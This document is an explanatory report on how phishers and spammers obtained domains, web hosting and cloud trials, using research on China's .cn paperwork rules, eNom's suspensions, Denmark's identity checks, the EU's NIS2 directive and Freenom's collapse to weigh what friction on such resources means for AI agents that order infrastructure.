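# Which resources AI agents should be able to obtain, judged by how criminals abused domains, hosting and cloud trials

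## How criminals obtain internet infrastructure, and why AI agents raise the same question

Anyone who puts a service on the internet needs a domain name, a computer to run the service on, and accounts with the companies that supply both. Those companies sell to strangers within minutes, sometimes for a dollar or less, and many take orders through an API, which lets software order a service without using a web page. Most customers are honest, but some buy a domain name to impersonate a bank. Suppliers rarely meet their customers and have little information for deciding who will be responsible for what a customer does with the purchase.

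The same question comes up when the customer is an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps with little supervision. An agent may order a domain or a server as one small step in a longer job, and the supplier sees only a request from software, presumably with somebody behind it. Criminals have ordered infrastructure in bulk for two decades, much of it through software, and researchers have measured which prices, limits and identity checks slowed them. This research is the most direct evidence available of what happens when software can obtain these resources cheaply.

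### What a phishing campaign has to obtain

In phishing, an attacker copies a trusted website, sends people a link to the copy and collects the passwords or card numbers they type in. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into stages. The attacker obtains infrastructure, sets up the fake site on it (often with a ready-made kit that takes no technical skill to use), sends out the link and collects data until browsers block the page or it goes offline. Companies that supply domain names and servers have their best chance to intervene at the first stage, before there are any victims.

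A domain is a readable name, such as example.com, that directs visitors to the numerical address of a server. Phishers want one that looks plausible in a text message and keeps working until the victims have clicked. A registry is the organisation that runs a top-level domain such as .com or .dk and sets its rules and wholesale price, and a registrar is a company that sells names to the public under those rules. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,591 top-level domains in July 2024. *Domain Name Industry*, published by ICANN, the nonprofit body that coordinates internet names, reports over a thousand accredited registrars. A buyer turned away by one seller can therefore try many others. ICANN's contracts oblige the registries of generic domains such as .com and .top to deal with abuse, but country registries such as Denmark's follow local law and their own policies.

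A web host rents out server space for websites. Many hosts also offer free accounts that include a subdomain, an address such as name.pages.dev under the host's own domain. A phisher can use such an account instead of buying a domain and renting a server. Strutt and Piscitello (2026) point out in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that, unlike a page on a bought domain, the phishing page benefits from the host's reputation and valid security certificate, and that many companies trust anything under such a domain. Some hosts also offer AI tools that can produce a near-identical copy of a brand's login page.

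A cloud trial gives new customers a limited amount of rented computing for free. Google Cloud offers $300 in credit for 90 days. Applicants must supply a credit card or other payment method, which Google uses to verify identity and reduce fraud, and nobody may sign up twice. Trial customers cannot attach graphics processors, request a higher quota or mine cryptocurrency. A phisher could run a fake site on a trial machine, as on any other server, but the computing power is itself worth stealing, which is presumably why Google bans mining.

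Criminals can also avoid buying a domain or hosting by breaking into a legitimate site and putting the fake page there. Oest and colleagues note that some phishing kits include tools for the break-in. Hacked domains are therefore always an alternative to maliciously registered ones, meaning those bought in order to commit abuse, and a control that raises the price of registering a domain makes hacking one relatively more attractive.

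### Why attackers need a steady supply

A blocklist is a list of domains or addresses that security firms have identified as harmful. Browsers, mail services and internet providers check these lists. Once a domain is listed, it is almost useless to the attacker, because many of the people it would have fooled get a warning or never receive the message.

How quickly this happens depends on where the measurement starts. Oest and colleagues used the systems of one large financial company to track traffic to 404,628 phishing addresses, mostly from 2018 and 2019. The average campaign drew its last victim 21 hours after its first. It was detected about nine hours after the first victim, and browser warnings peaked seven hours later. In *7 Days Later* (2025), Lee, Lim and colleagues checked 286,237 reported phishing pages every half-hour and found that the median page survived for 5.46 hours after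 the report. The mean was 54 hours because a minority of pages lasted for weeks.

"Hours or days" is a fair description of a malicious domain's working life, but the time since its purchase is much longer. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) found a median of 16.3 days between a malicious domain's registration and its appearance on a blocklist. Some of that is probably idle time, since attackers may leave a domain unused for a while so that it looks less new. Phishing domains then took another 11.5 days on average to disappear from the registry.

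Because each domain name works only briefly, attackers have what Nosyk and colleagues describe as a constant need for single-use names. An attacker who wanted to keep one fake bank page in front of victims for thirty days, and lost each name after 21 hours, would need about 34. *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026), by Interisle, a consulting firm that tracks domain abuse, put the number of domains used in attacks over a year at nearly 24 million. Interisle (2026) also estimated that criminals bought at least a tenth of all new generic domains in 2025.

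Not every attack depends on this supply. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and some campaigns stayed online for up to nine months on a single hacked domain. Scams that do not ask for a password also attract less attention. *ReDence* (2026), which presents an automated scam detector, confirmed 4,042 scam sites in October 2026 and checked them against four widely used browser protections. Together the four flagged 27.5% of the sites at first. They caught 61.2% of those that harvested login details but only 17.4% of the others, which included fake shops and loan offers. The sites were new when checked, which lowers both figures but hardly explains the gap between them. A fake shop that stays off the blocklists needs no replacement domain, so a higher price for domains would barely affect its owner.

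### The cost of the next one

For an attacker who does need replacements, the figure that counts is the cost of the next domain or account. A simple formula separates its parts. It is an illustration and comes from none of the studies:

**cost per unit = p + a/q**

Here *p* is the price of one unit, *a* is the cost of a new account, and *q* is the number of units one account yields before the supplier closes it or its quota runs out.

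Take a domain at $1 and an account that costs $2 to set up, counting the email address, the phone number and the time. If the account yields 100 domains, each one costs the attacker $1.02. Now the registrar imposes a quota of five domains per account, and the cost rises to $1.40. With cheaper or dearer accounts the same quota has very different effects:

| Cost of a fresh account | Cost per domain at 100 per account | Cost per domain at 5 per account |
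|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| $2 | $1.02 | $1.40 |
| $50 | $1.50 | $11.00 |

A quota's effectiveness depends on the price of a new account. The quota adds about two cents to the cost of each domain when an account costs ten cents, and $9.50 when an account costs $50.

When a resource is free, *p* is zero and the only expense is the account. Google's trial is the limiting case because each customer gets only one, so *q* is 1 and the cost to a thief is exactly *a*, the cost of passing for a new customer. Stolen cards have a similar effect on paid resources, since the card's owner or the bank ends up paying *p*.

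Friction is anything that makes a resource slower to obtain, more expensive or more traceable. A higher price affects *p*, and a quota affects *q*. An identity check, which finance and cloud policy call "know your customer" (KYC), mostly affects *a*. The formula leaves out delay and, more seriously, revenue. Friction stops an attack only when the next unit costs more than the attacker expects to earn from it. An extra dollar per domain might end a spam campaign that earns cents per domain, but make no difference to a fake bank page that empties one savings account.

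### How researchers count abuse

Judging whether friction worked requires knowing the total amount of abuse, which nobody can observe. Researchers mostly count what is on blocklists. Interisle's *Research Methodology* describes the firm's counts as a floor and says that any two lists usually have little overlap. The choice of lists can change the count tenfold. For November 2025, Interisle found 299,369 phishing domains, while the NetBeacon Institute, which also tracks domain abuse but draws on fewer lists, found 28,076. In the .icu domain, NetBeacon counted 554 new malicious names of all the kinds it tracks, while Interisle counted 8,683 for phishing alone. Interisle made this comparison to defend its own method, but whichever figure is closer to the truth, comparing abuse before and after a control means little unless both numbers come from the same lists.

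Blocklists also mix hacked sites with bought domains, and a price or an identity check at the registrar can affect only the bought ones. Interisle sorts them mainly by age, treating a domain as bought for abuse if it reached a blocklist within 90 days of registration. It also looks for telltale words, brand names and signs of batch buying. The age rule misses domains that attackers leave idle for longer. Strutt and Piscitello report that, by these methods, about three quarters of phishing domains in recent years were bought for abuse. Lim and colleagues sorted domains by features of the name and by batch buying, and put the share at 66.1%.

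Some of that difference comes from definitions. The domains that Lim and colleagues classed as hacked had a median age of 86 days when they were blocklisted, so at least half of those with a known registration date would count as bought under Interisle's rule. Interisle's reading seems more likely for these younger domains, since an honest site less than three months old has had little time to attract a break-in.

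Free subdomains add almost nothing to domain totals. Interisle counts the parent domain once, however many abusive addresses sit under it, so a thousand phishing pages under web.app add one to the total. If a price rise drove phishers from bought domains to free hosting accounts, the domain count would fall and the price rise would look like a success, even though there were as many victims as before.

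Displacement occurs when abuse moves to another supplier or resource after a control is introduced, leaving the total unchanged. Abuse can move from one registrar to another, between top-level domains, or from bought domains to hacked ones. Interisle notes that such movements often last less than four months, so annual figures can hide them. Figures can also suggest displacement where there was none. When abuse rises at one registrar just after a crackdown at another, counts alone cannot show whether the same criminals moved or a different group would have bought there anyway.

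Claims that a control "worked" can therefore mean quite different things, and it helps to keep three outcomes apart:

- **Abuse fell overall.** The total across suppliers and resources went down, even after allowing for whatever moved.
- **Abuse fell locally.** It went down at the supplier or top-level domain that introduced the control, while the total held steady or nobody measured it.
- **Abuse did not fall.** Even the place with the control saw no lasting drop.

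Most suppliers can observe only their own customers, so they can usually report no more than a fall in abuse on their own services. Such a fall is weak evidence that abuse fell overall, because buyers may have moved to other suppliers. It is also weak evidence against a control that every supplier might adopt, because those buyers would then have fewer places to go.

### Agents, principals and accountability

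Since April 2026, an AI agent has been able to open an account with the hosting company Cloudflare, buy a domain and put a site online for a user who is signed in to the payments company Stripe. If the user already has a payment method on file, they only have to accept Cloudflare's terms (Cloudflare, 2026). Since June 2026, an agent has also been able to put a site online without any sign-up, and Cloudflare takes the site down after 60 minutes unless someone claims the account (Cloudflare, *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments*, 2026).

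An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The accountability level of an order is how reliably the supplier can trace the agent's actions to a principal who will face the consequences of abuse. Tracing alone is not enough. A stolen card number leads to the card's owner, who is the wrong person, and a genuine passport is of limited use if its holder lives where no court will act on a complaint.

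When a registrar sells domains through resellers, ICANN holds it accountable for every registration they make, so each sale involves a company that could lose its accreditation. An agent is also an intermediary, but it has no accreditation and loses nothing when its account is closed. Any deterrent has to reach the principal, and in the formula it does so through *a*. A principal whom the supplier cannot identify can replace a closed account by signing up again, but the supplier may refuse to sell again to one it knows by name.

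## Identity papers for a domain name: China and Denmark

China's registry began requiring paper documents from buyers in December 2009, and Denmark's began checking the identities of new and existing customers in November 2017. Abuse fell steeply under both .cn and .dk. Researchers found that the spammers who had been using .cn switched to Russian domains within weeks. Nobody seems to have tracked what the operators of the Danish scam shops did next.

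### China: spammers move from .cn to .ru

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) runs the .cn registry. For much of 2007 and 2008 it offered domains for one yuan (about $0.10 to $0.15 at the time) and asked for few documents. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) describes how .cn became popular with spammers, who used near-random names only briefly to stay ahead of blocklists. On 11 December 2009 CNNIC announced new rules, which took effect three days later. Buyers had to submit formal paper documents for validation. The rules also limited individual registrations and restricted the customers of registrars outside China. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

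In the earlier illustration, an attacker needs 34 names to keep one fake page online for thirty days. Those names would have cost $3 to $5 in total at the promotional price. At the new price they cost about $340, and the attacker also has to complete the paperwork.

To see how spammers reacted, Liu and colleagues gathered data from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010. They extracted links from three feeds of spam sent to decoy mail domains and decoy email accounts. They also took daily snapshots of URIBL, a blocklist that mail systems use to filter spam. Because the feeds show only when spammers stopped using .cn names, and not when they stopped buying them, the researchers also drew a random sample of 1,000 domains from the spam and looked up when each one had been registered.

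Using the dates also avoids a distortion in the feeds. During these months Rustock, a network of hijacked computers, sent floods of spam containing random .com names, most of them unregistered, to clog the blocklists. The number of .com names in the feeds jumped without a similar jump in .com registrations.

Spammers' purchases of .cn domains had been rising in late November, fell around the time of the announcement and had nearly stopped a few days later. They kept using .cn domains in spam for about six more weeks, apparently because they had stockpiled cheap ones, then switched to using .ru domains within one week in late January. They had rarely registered .ru domains before December, but they bought a burst of them immediately after the Chinese rules changed, and from mid-January they were buying about as many as they had once bought under .cn. The total volume of spam did not change.

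Abuse therefore fell under .cn but not overall. The shift is hard to explain as coincidence, because spammers' purchases of .ru domains rose from almost nothing to the old .cn level within weeks, while new spam domains under .com, .net and .org held steady. Both the blocklist and the spam feeds recorded the same switch.

It is much less clear which part of the new policy drove the spammers out, because the price and the paperwork changed together. Liu and colleagues conclude that spammers are sensitive to price and moved to the next cheapest top-level domain. That is plausible, but a spammer with no acceptable documents would have had to leave at any price. The size of the price rise in December 2009 is also uncertain, because the one-yuan offer dates from 2007 and 2008. The case also provides little evidence on how well the document check would have withstood forgery, because spammers had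 no reason to forge anything while .ru was open and cheap.

Much of the fall in .cn purchases came before the announcement. Liu and colleagues suspect that some spammers had advance word of it, and the study's seven-day averaging may also have made a sudden stop look as if it began a few days early. Neither explanation affects the main result, since the spammers did not return to .cn during the following three months.

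### eNom: taking domains away after the sale

Liu and colleagues also studied eNom, a registrar that suspended domains already in use rather than changing its sales rules. eNom had more than 8% of the world market for domain registrations, and critics accused it of ignoring complaints about illegal online pharmacies. On 21 September 2010 it made an agreement with LegitScript, a company that verifies online pharmacies. LegitScript would identify customers who were breaking US pharmacy law, and eNom would act against them. eNom put their domains on hold, which stopped the domains from working, and told the owners that they could not transfer them elsewhere.

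By visiting sites that spam had advertised that autumn, Liu and colleagues identified 14,286 .com domains that led to online pharmacies. Spammers had registered 1,223 of these through eNom. By late January 2011 their fates were as follows:

| What happened to the domain | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| eNom suspended it | 825 | 67% |
| It was still active | 190 | 16% |
| The owner moved it to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
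| It no longer appeared in the .com zone | 57 | 5% |

Of the 151 transfers, 100 went to one registrar, Realtime, over three days in late October. These domains belonged to RX-Promotion, a scheme in which spammers advertised pharmacies as affiliates, and the transfers were probably an attempt to escape further suspensions.

eNom's suspensions cost spammers more per domain than China's new rules did. CNNIC's rules left existing names working, so spammers could keep using the ones they had bought. When a name is suspended, its owner loses the purchase price and any value added since, such as a good position in search results. Liu and colleagues suggest that owners bothered to transfer only names with such added value.

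The 67% figure probably overstates the losses. Most of the suspensions came on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the period in which spam had advertised the domains. Earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite found that one botnet's spam domains were in use for less than six days on average, so spammers had presumably finished with many of the names before they were suspended. Pharmacy domains also disappeared at other registrars, where 47% of 13,063 left the .com zone before they expired. At eNom the figure was 72%, counting suspended and delisted names together. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the agreement accounted for the loss of about a quarter of eNom's pharmacy domains.

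The larger limitation was that eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy domains. Even perfect enforcement would have left the rest untouched, and a spammer who lost a name could buy the next one from a different company. Liu and colleagues conclude that a higher minimum price worldwide would probably slow spammers, while a local price rise would have little effect. There were about 270 top-level domains when they wrote and nearly 1,600 in 2024, so a displaced buyer now has far more to choose from.

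### Denmark: checking the customers it already had

The Danish registry had a different problem. Many web shops under .dk looked normal but sold counterfeit goods or collected card numbers. DIFO is responsible for .dk, and its registry company, DK Hostmaster, is now called Punktum dk. According to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*, a contractor surveyed the zone in November 2017 and found 3,075 suspected scam shops, or 6.73% of all active .dk shops.

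Until November 2017, the registry relied largely on the post. It sent a letter to everyone who registered a domain, so that anyone whose identity had been stolen would find out, and DIFO also validated foreign customers by letter. It then replaced this system with two kinds of check.

Danish customers had to log in with NemID, the national electronic identity, which MitID has since replaced. The registry then looks the person or company up in the national population or business register. Foreigners have no such login, so the registry gives each one a risk score. DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018), a slide presentation, mentions spam records, characteristics of the registration and lessons from more than 2,000 earlier seizures as inputs. At the time, the score led to one of three outcomes:

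- **No risk found:** the domain went live.
- **Low risk:** the domain went live, but the customer had 30 days to prove their identity or lose it.
- **High risk:** the domain stayed inactive until the customer had proved their identity.

By the end of March 2018, the number of suspected scam shops had dropped from 3,075 to 475. The registry then tightened the checks on foreigners, and DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* reports that about 50 remained, or 0.12% of .dk shops.

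These figures come from a registry that benefits from reporting success, and the contractor counted suspected rather than proven shops. Police were also seizing .dk domains through the courts during the same months. The local fall in suspected shops is still convincing, because the registry caused most of it directly. By June 2018 it had removed 3,816 domains whose holders had not documented their identity, more than the original number of suspected shops. A note on the slides mentions only four cases of rejected documents, which suggests that almost everyone else who lost a domain never tried to pass the identity check.

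The main difference from China is that the Danish check applied to existing customers. Chinese spammers had six weeks' worth of domains to use up, but a scam shop already running under .dk had to identify its owner or close. Fake shops are also vulnerable to this kind of check because they need to keep the domains they have, whereas a higher price for new domains hardly affects them.

The fall in scam shops is poor evidence that the same identity check would stop phishing, unless the registry keeps the domain inactive until the customer has passed. Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants* describes the current process. A new customer who gives a Danish address has 30 days to complete the MitID check, and a foreigner whom the risk engine flags has 25 days to send documents. If the customer misses the deadline, the registry suspends the domain for another 30 days and then cancels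 it. The average phishing campaign in Oest and colleagues' data lasted 21 hours, so it would be over weeks before either deadline.

Punktum dk is moving in that direction. In *dk a secure domain*, its report on abuse in 2025, the registry expects the deadline to shrink from 30 days to ten or fewer for domains that have drawn a complaint or turned up in its abuse monitoring.

### Did the Danish scam shops move elsewhere?

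DIFO's figures are not enough to answer this, because they measure the number of shops under .dk and don't track the people who ran them. The contractor also looked at other zones but examined only .dk and Sweden's .se completely.

Moving to another country's domains may have been easy. The EU's intellectual property office had already found the same kind of shop in Sweden, Germany, Britain and Spain, on an even larger scale than it had expected. Securing Industry reported that the office's research indicated that thousands of apparently unrelated shops probably belonged to one or a few businesses. A business of that size would presumably have domains in several countries and could shift its effort from one to another. Repeating the four-country count a year after the Danish checks began would have been a fair test of whether the shops had moved.

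The limited evidence available comes from much later. Danish internet providers block sites on court orders, and the blocklist had 3,578 domains, according to Punktum dk's report on 2025. Only seven were .dk names, compared with 1,009 under .com. Of the 2,995 domains that courts had ordered blocked over intellectual property, two were .dk names. Danes still encounter illegal sites, but nearly all of them are outside .dk.

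This is consistent with displacement but falls well short of showing it. The report gives no comparable list from 2017, and many of the sites may never have been candidates for a .dk name. The authorities can also go directly to the registry about a .dk domain, so fewer .dk domains would end up on a provider's blocklist even without displacement.

Shops that pose as Danish do not need a Danish domain either. The Local reported a warning from Denmark's consumer ombudsman about shops that appear Danish but are run from far away, and the examples included .com as well as .dk names. If Danish shoppers trust .dk more, a .com address may be less useful to a scammer, and the checks could have reduced the number of victims even if every shop moved. There are no figures on victims to test this.

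The registry's leaders have not claimed to have solved the wider problem. In *Fighting online crime is a long and tough battle*, Truelsen, then head of DK Hostmaster, compared the work to a fairground game in which crocodiles keep popping up from different holes. DIFO likewise concedes in its slides that a registry can remove a domain but not the underlying trade in counterfeits.

The local effect seems to have lasted. Punktum dk's *We work for safety on the internet* reports no significant problem with fraudulent shops since the checks began. The Dutch registry, SIDN, has relied more on finding fake shops after they open. Moura describes two studies there that led registrars to take down 4,455 shops. Some sellers responded by dropping brand names from their page titles, which hid them from one of the detectors. In 2025 the registry still handled roughly 5,000 reports of possible fake shops,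 according to SIDN's *5,000 reports about fake .nl webshops in 2025*. The comparison is rough, because reports are not confirmed shops and the two zones differ in other ways, but it suggests that takedowns alone leave a registry dealing with a steady stream of new shops.

### What European law requires in 2026

If abuse moves to the registries with the weakest identity checks, the obvious remedy is to require checks at all of them. The European Union (2022) took a step towards this with Article 28 of its NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law. Member states must require registries and registrars to keep accurate records of each domain holder's name, email address and telephone number, and to have procedures for verifying them. Registries and registrars must also publish data that are not personal, such as a company's name, and answer lawful requests for personal data within 72 hours.

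In the directive's preamble, the European Union asks companies to verify at least one means of contact, before or after registration. A confirmation link in an email would satisfy that. Clicking the link proves that a person or a program can read the inbox, which adds very little to the cost of a new account. Denmark's MitID check goes much further.

Article 28 of NIS2 also leaves much to each country. SIDN's *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* points out that the article does not specify who must verify the data, which data, or how. Member states' experts have issued joint recommendations that favour risk-based checks, but these are not binding, as the DNS Research Federation's *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance* explains.

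A directive also has to pass into national law before companies must follow it, and progress has been uneven. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court because they were more than 20 months late, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. Elsewhere the rules now apply in different forms:

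- **Germany:** the law took effect in December 2025. By March 2026 the hosting company IONOS had made all its business customers' registration data public, as webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026) reported.
- **Denmark:** since January 2026 a new domain has had to stay inactive until the holder's email address or phone number passes validation. Punktum dk describes a 72-hour exception for cases where validation is technically impossible.
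- **Croatia:** in June 2026 a .hr domain could still go live before anyone had validated its owner, according to IP Twins' *NIS2 for domain name managers* (2026).
- **Austria:** nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026* gives 1 October 2026 as the date the law takes effect.

On paper, the directive also covers registrars based outside the EU that offer services there, which would include many sellers of .com domains. They must appoint a representative in the EU and follow the same rules. Enforcement is weaker because the directive's large fines, with maximums of at least €7 million or €10 million depending on the type of company, apply to breaches of other articles, and each country sets its own penalty for Article 28. Moynihan, in *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2*, found that the Czech bill proposed a fine of 50 million koruna, about $2 million, while other countries might settle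 for a simple email check to attract registrars. She warns of forum shopping, in which companies choose the most lenient country. This would displace sellers without requiring buyers to move.

### The costs of asking for papers

Identity rules also impose costs on people who have done nothing wrong, and the figures on spam and scam shops leave those costs out.

The most immediate concern is privacy. Until 2018 anyone could look up the name and contact details behind a domain. Registries then removed personal data from public view because of the EU's data protection law. Punktum dk still publishes the names of .dk holders unless they have name and address protection, and it says publication helped drive out scam shops. Someone who runs a support site for an illness, or who is hiding from a violent former partner, may have good reason to stay unlisted. Punktum dk says the identity check helps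 it preserve the anonymity of people listed as anonymous in the national register. This answers the concern for those people, but not for others who would prefer to stay unlisted.

However, a registry can verify a name without publishing it, which removes most of this harm. The stored records are still a risk. Moynihan notes that Croatian law requires registries and registrars to keep registration data for 25 years after the holder's right to the domain ends, which leaves a lot of data that a thief or a future government could obtain.

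Government misuse of identity records is a harder problem. CNNIC's paperwork requirement tied new .cn domains to documented buyers in a country that imprisons people for what they publish. The restrictions on foreign registrars' customers probably also made it harder to hold a .cn name through a company outside the authorities' reach. Liu and colleagues measured spam, so their results don't show how many honest sites the rules closed or deterred.

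DIFO says that in Denmark it checks who holds a domain and leaves the content to the police and courts. But when Punktum dk learns of suspected abuse, it starts a full identity check on any holder who has not yet had one. In 2025 it suspended 12 domains after complaints, nine of them for inaccurate contact information. An anonymous critic could therefore lose a domain after a complaint without anybody ruling on what the critic had written. Denmark's courts and press make such misuse of the check less likely than it would be in China, but another country could copy the check without having those institutions.

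Some honest people cannot pass identity checks. If the Danish risk engine flags a private individual abroad, that person must send photo identification, proof of address and a selfie. A refugee without a passport or a person without a fixed address may be able to supply only the selfie. Foreigners who are not flagged only have to confirm an email address, so the risk score spares many people the problem. It may also concentrate the burden on certain nationalities, but outsiders cannot tell because DIFO has described the score's inputs only in general terms.

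In the cost formula, an identity check raises *a*, the price of a new account, no higher than the price of passing as someone else. MitID is an improvement on posted letters because a thief needs the victim's login, not just a name and address. However, it does not stop people from lending out their identities for money. A stolen identity that passes the check also does more damage than an invented name, because it leads the police to an innocent person.

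The near-absence of rejected documents in Denmark is weak reassurance that criminals won't forge papers or steal identities. Scammers in 2018 could use many other top-level domains, just as Chinese spammers could use .ru, and abandoning a .dk name was easier than forging a passport. If every registry asked for papers, criminals would have much more reason to try forgery and identity theft.

Registries mostly argue for checking fewer people. CENTR, the association of European country registries, says in *Member States guidance on NIS 2 Article 28 implementation around the corner* that the majority of domain holders should not suffer for the actions of a few. Belgium's registry applies this idea with RegCheck, a tool that flags suspicious registrations and keeps those domains inactive until the buyer passes an identity check. Because the check comes before activation, it can work against phishing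 as well as fake shops. According to JD Supra's *DNS Belgium leverages AI with RegCheck tool*, malicious registrations fell by 30% in the seven months after launch, compared with the same months a year earlier. That figure is local and doesn't measure whether abusers moved to other registries, and a buyer who avoids being flagged never has to prove their identity. But honest Belgians can still register a domain without sending anyone a passport, and if a registry can identify its riskier customers, checking only them seems better than checking everyone.

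## Free domains and free web hosting: what happened when Freenom stopped

Unlike China's and Denmark's registries, Freenom, a Dutch company that ran five national top-level domains, asked its customers for almost nothing and gave most of its domain names away. Phishers registered them in large numbers until Freenom stopped accepting registrations in early 2023. Phishing under its domains then nearly disappeared, but phishers used about as many domains worldwide in the following year as in the year before. Interisle believes that many of them switched to cheap paid domains or free subdomains, and the evidence is stronger for the switch to paid domains.

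### How Freenom made money from free names

Freenom ran .tk (Tokelau), .ml (Mali), .ga (Gabon), .cf (Central African Republic) and .gq (Equatorial Guinea). *Free domains put Mali back on the map for phishing*, by Netcraft, a security firm that blocks and removes fraudulent sites, describes how sign-up worked in 2013. A customer only had to give a valid email address and solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated sign-ups. Any name of four or more characters was then free for up to a year, with unlimited renewals.

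Freenom took back free names when they expired or when it suspended them for abuse, then earned advertising money from their visitors, according to Domain Incite's *Freenom is back, but no longer free*. Krebs on Security (2023) adds that Freenom could reclaim a free name at any time and send its traffic elsewhere, including to adult sites. Phishing links stay in people's inboxes after the fake page has gone, so a suspended phishing domain presumably still had visitors who could earn Freenom money. Freenom therefore had little financial reason to turn phishers away.

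Abuse followed quickly when Freenom made Mali's .ml domain names free in July 2013. Over the next two months, Netcraft saw more cybercrime under .ml than under any other top-level domain, according to its *Impact of Freenom halting registrations on cybercrime*. The EU's *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found all five of Freenom's top-level domains among the ten that phishers abused most, and named the lack of fees as the most likely reason. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2023* (2023) put Freenom's share of all phishing domains in 2022 at 14%.

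In a statistical model of phishing reports from 2015, covering 891 top-level domains, free registration was associated with 331 times as many phishing domains, after adjusting for size, age, registration rules and several other features. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35 to about 3,200. The multiplier is *e* raised to the model's coefficient for free registration, which was 5.804 with a standard error of 1.150.

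Even the low end is a large effect, but price may not be the only cause. Freenom ran all five free top-level domains, so the model cannot separate the effect of a zero price from the effect of how Freenom handled complaints. The data also included hacked sites, whose number should not depend on the registration price.

The history of .tk suggests that how abuse was handled did matter. Phishers used .tk heavily in 2011, and its registrar responded by giving trusted partners an interface for shutting down .tk sites themselves. Phishing pages on .tk soon stayed up for much less time, and by 2013 .tk was no longer among the fifty worst top-level domains in Netcraft's ranking, although its names were still free. The improvement does not seem to have lasted, since .tk had more phishing domains than any other top-level domain except .com in Interisle's study for 2021.

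### The lawsuit, the halt and the return

Meta, which owns Facebook, sued Freenom in December 2022. It withdrew the case after the court refused to keep it secret, and filed again in March 2023. Meta accused Freenom of ignoring complaints and of holding thousands of names that imitated Meta's brands, such as faceb00k.ga. It sought $100,000 for each of 5,000 names, or $500 million. Freenom replied that Meta had access to a tool for switching off such domains and had never used it. In the Netherlands, where Freenom was based, an investor had also persuaded an Amsterdam court to put a supervisory director on the company's board.

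Netcraft says Freenom stopped accepting registrations in March 2023, while Interisle says January. Domain Incite reported that nobody had been able to register a name since at least 1 January, and that Freenom's website listed technical problems as the reason. January therefore seems more likely, and March may be when the halt became widely known.

The rest of the business came apart over the following year:

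- **June and July 2023:** Gabon and then Mali took back control of their domains.
- **November 2023:** ICANN ended Freenom's accreditation as a registrar, after the company had failed to resolve three breach notices.
- **February 2024:** Freenom settled with Meta and announced that it was leaving the domain business.
- **March 2024:** Netcraft found that 12.6 million names under .tk, .cf and .gq had stopped working, 98.7% of those that had worked a month earlier.

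Honest customers lost domains too. When Gabon took over .ga, more than 99.99% of its domains stopped working, and owners who wanted theirs back had to contact their registrars. Netcraft found that even domains people had paid for were exposed to hijacking during the handover. For example, the owner of asti.ga was able to register it again with another company before the old registration had been transferred. Most of the millions of deleted .ga domains probably belonged to Freenom, which was using them for advertising, so the number of honest sites was much smaller than the total.

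Freenom returned about two and a half years after Meta's lawsuit, selling .tk, .cf and .gq names from €8.22 a year. Domain Incite noticed that facebooklogin.tk appeared to be available, so the company does not seem to screen out even obvious imitations. But the price may be enough to keep phishers away, since many generic domains cost under $2. The 34 names in the earlier illustration of a thirty-day campaign would have been free under the old Freenom and would now cost about €280.

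### Phishing after the halt

Netcraft blocked 2,865 phishing domains under Freenom's top-level domains in January 2023 and 462 in June, a fall of 84%. If Freenom had already stopped registrations by the start of January, the January figure includes phishers using up names they already had, and the full fall was larger. Lim and colleagues, using different lists, counted 10,931 Freenom phishing domains in 2022 and 52 in 2024. Phishing under Freenom's domains almost certainly fell, since phishers could not get new names there.

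The worldwide count of phishing domains also fell for a few months. Interisle counted 426,364 between November 2022 and January 2023, and 208,031 in the next three months. Freenom probably explains only part of this drop, because the count fell by about half and Freenom's share of phishing domains in 2022 was only 14%. Phishers had also bought an unusually large number of .us names in January, and that spike then ended.

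Phishers seemed to have recovered by January 2024, according to Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024). In the year to April 2024 they used 1,117,670 domains, 1% fewer than the year before. The share under newer generic top-level domains, such as .top and .xyz, rose from 25% to 42%, while the number under national top-level domains fell by a fifth.

Interisle attributes part of this shift to Freenom's former users moving to the cheapest generic names. Of the 35 generic domains it compared on price, mostly those with the highest rates of phishing, 27 were available for under $2, which is close enough to free that most phishers could have afforded to switch. But Interisle also says that Freenom's closure does not explain the whole increase, because some registries were competing for customers with very low prices anyway.

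Lim and colleagues suggest that phishers moved to .cn instead, noting that their use of it rose as Freenom's free names disappeared. But Interisle found that .cn phishing domains fell from 117,785 in the year to April 2023 to 55,627 in the next. The two teams used different lists and periods, so both trends may be accurate for what they measured. Because they conflict, though, the rise in .cn phishing is poor evidence of where Freenom's users went.

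Krebs on Security reported in May 2023 that lawsuits against registrars had had little effect on the overall number of phishing attacks. Interisle's Dave Piscitello told the site that litigation was like a standing eight count, the pause a boxing referee gives a hurt fighter. Interisle's yearly phishing totals kept rising, but growth dropped from 65% in the year to April 2023 to 3% in the year after. Freenom's closure may have prevented some attacks. Interisle lists it as one possible reason for the slowdown, along with police action and changes in how its sources report phishing.

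Figures from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that supplies some of Interisle's data, show a different pattern. APWG's *Trends Report Q2 2026* gives 425,808 phishing attacks for June 2026, the highest monthly total since April 2023. By that count, phishing stayed below its April 2023 level for three years. Freenom had already stopped by April 2023, so its closure does not neatly explain the later decline either.

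### Why a free subdomain suits a phisher

Phishers can still avoid paying by opening a free hosting account. Vercel, which hosts web applications, gives each new project an address based on the name the customer chooses. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* reports that phishers obtained hundreds of these addresses, such as v3-pancakeswap.vercel.app, to target users of the cryptocurrency exchange PancakeSwap. The phisher gets a misleading name and a server in one step, with no payment that could later identify them.

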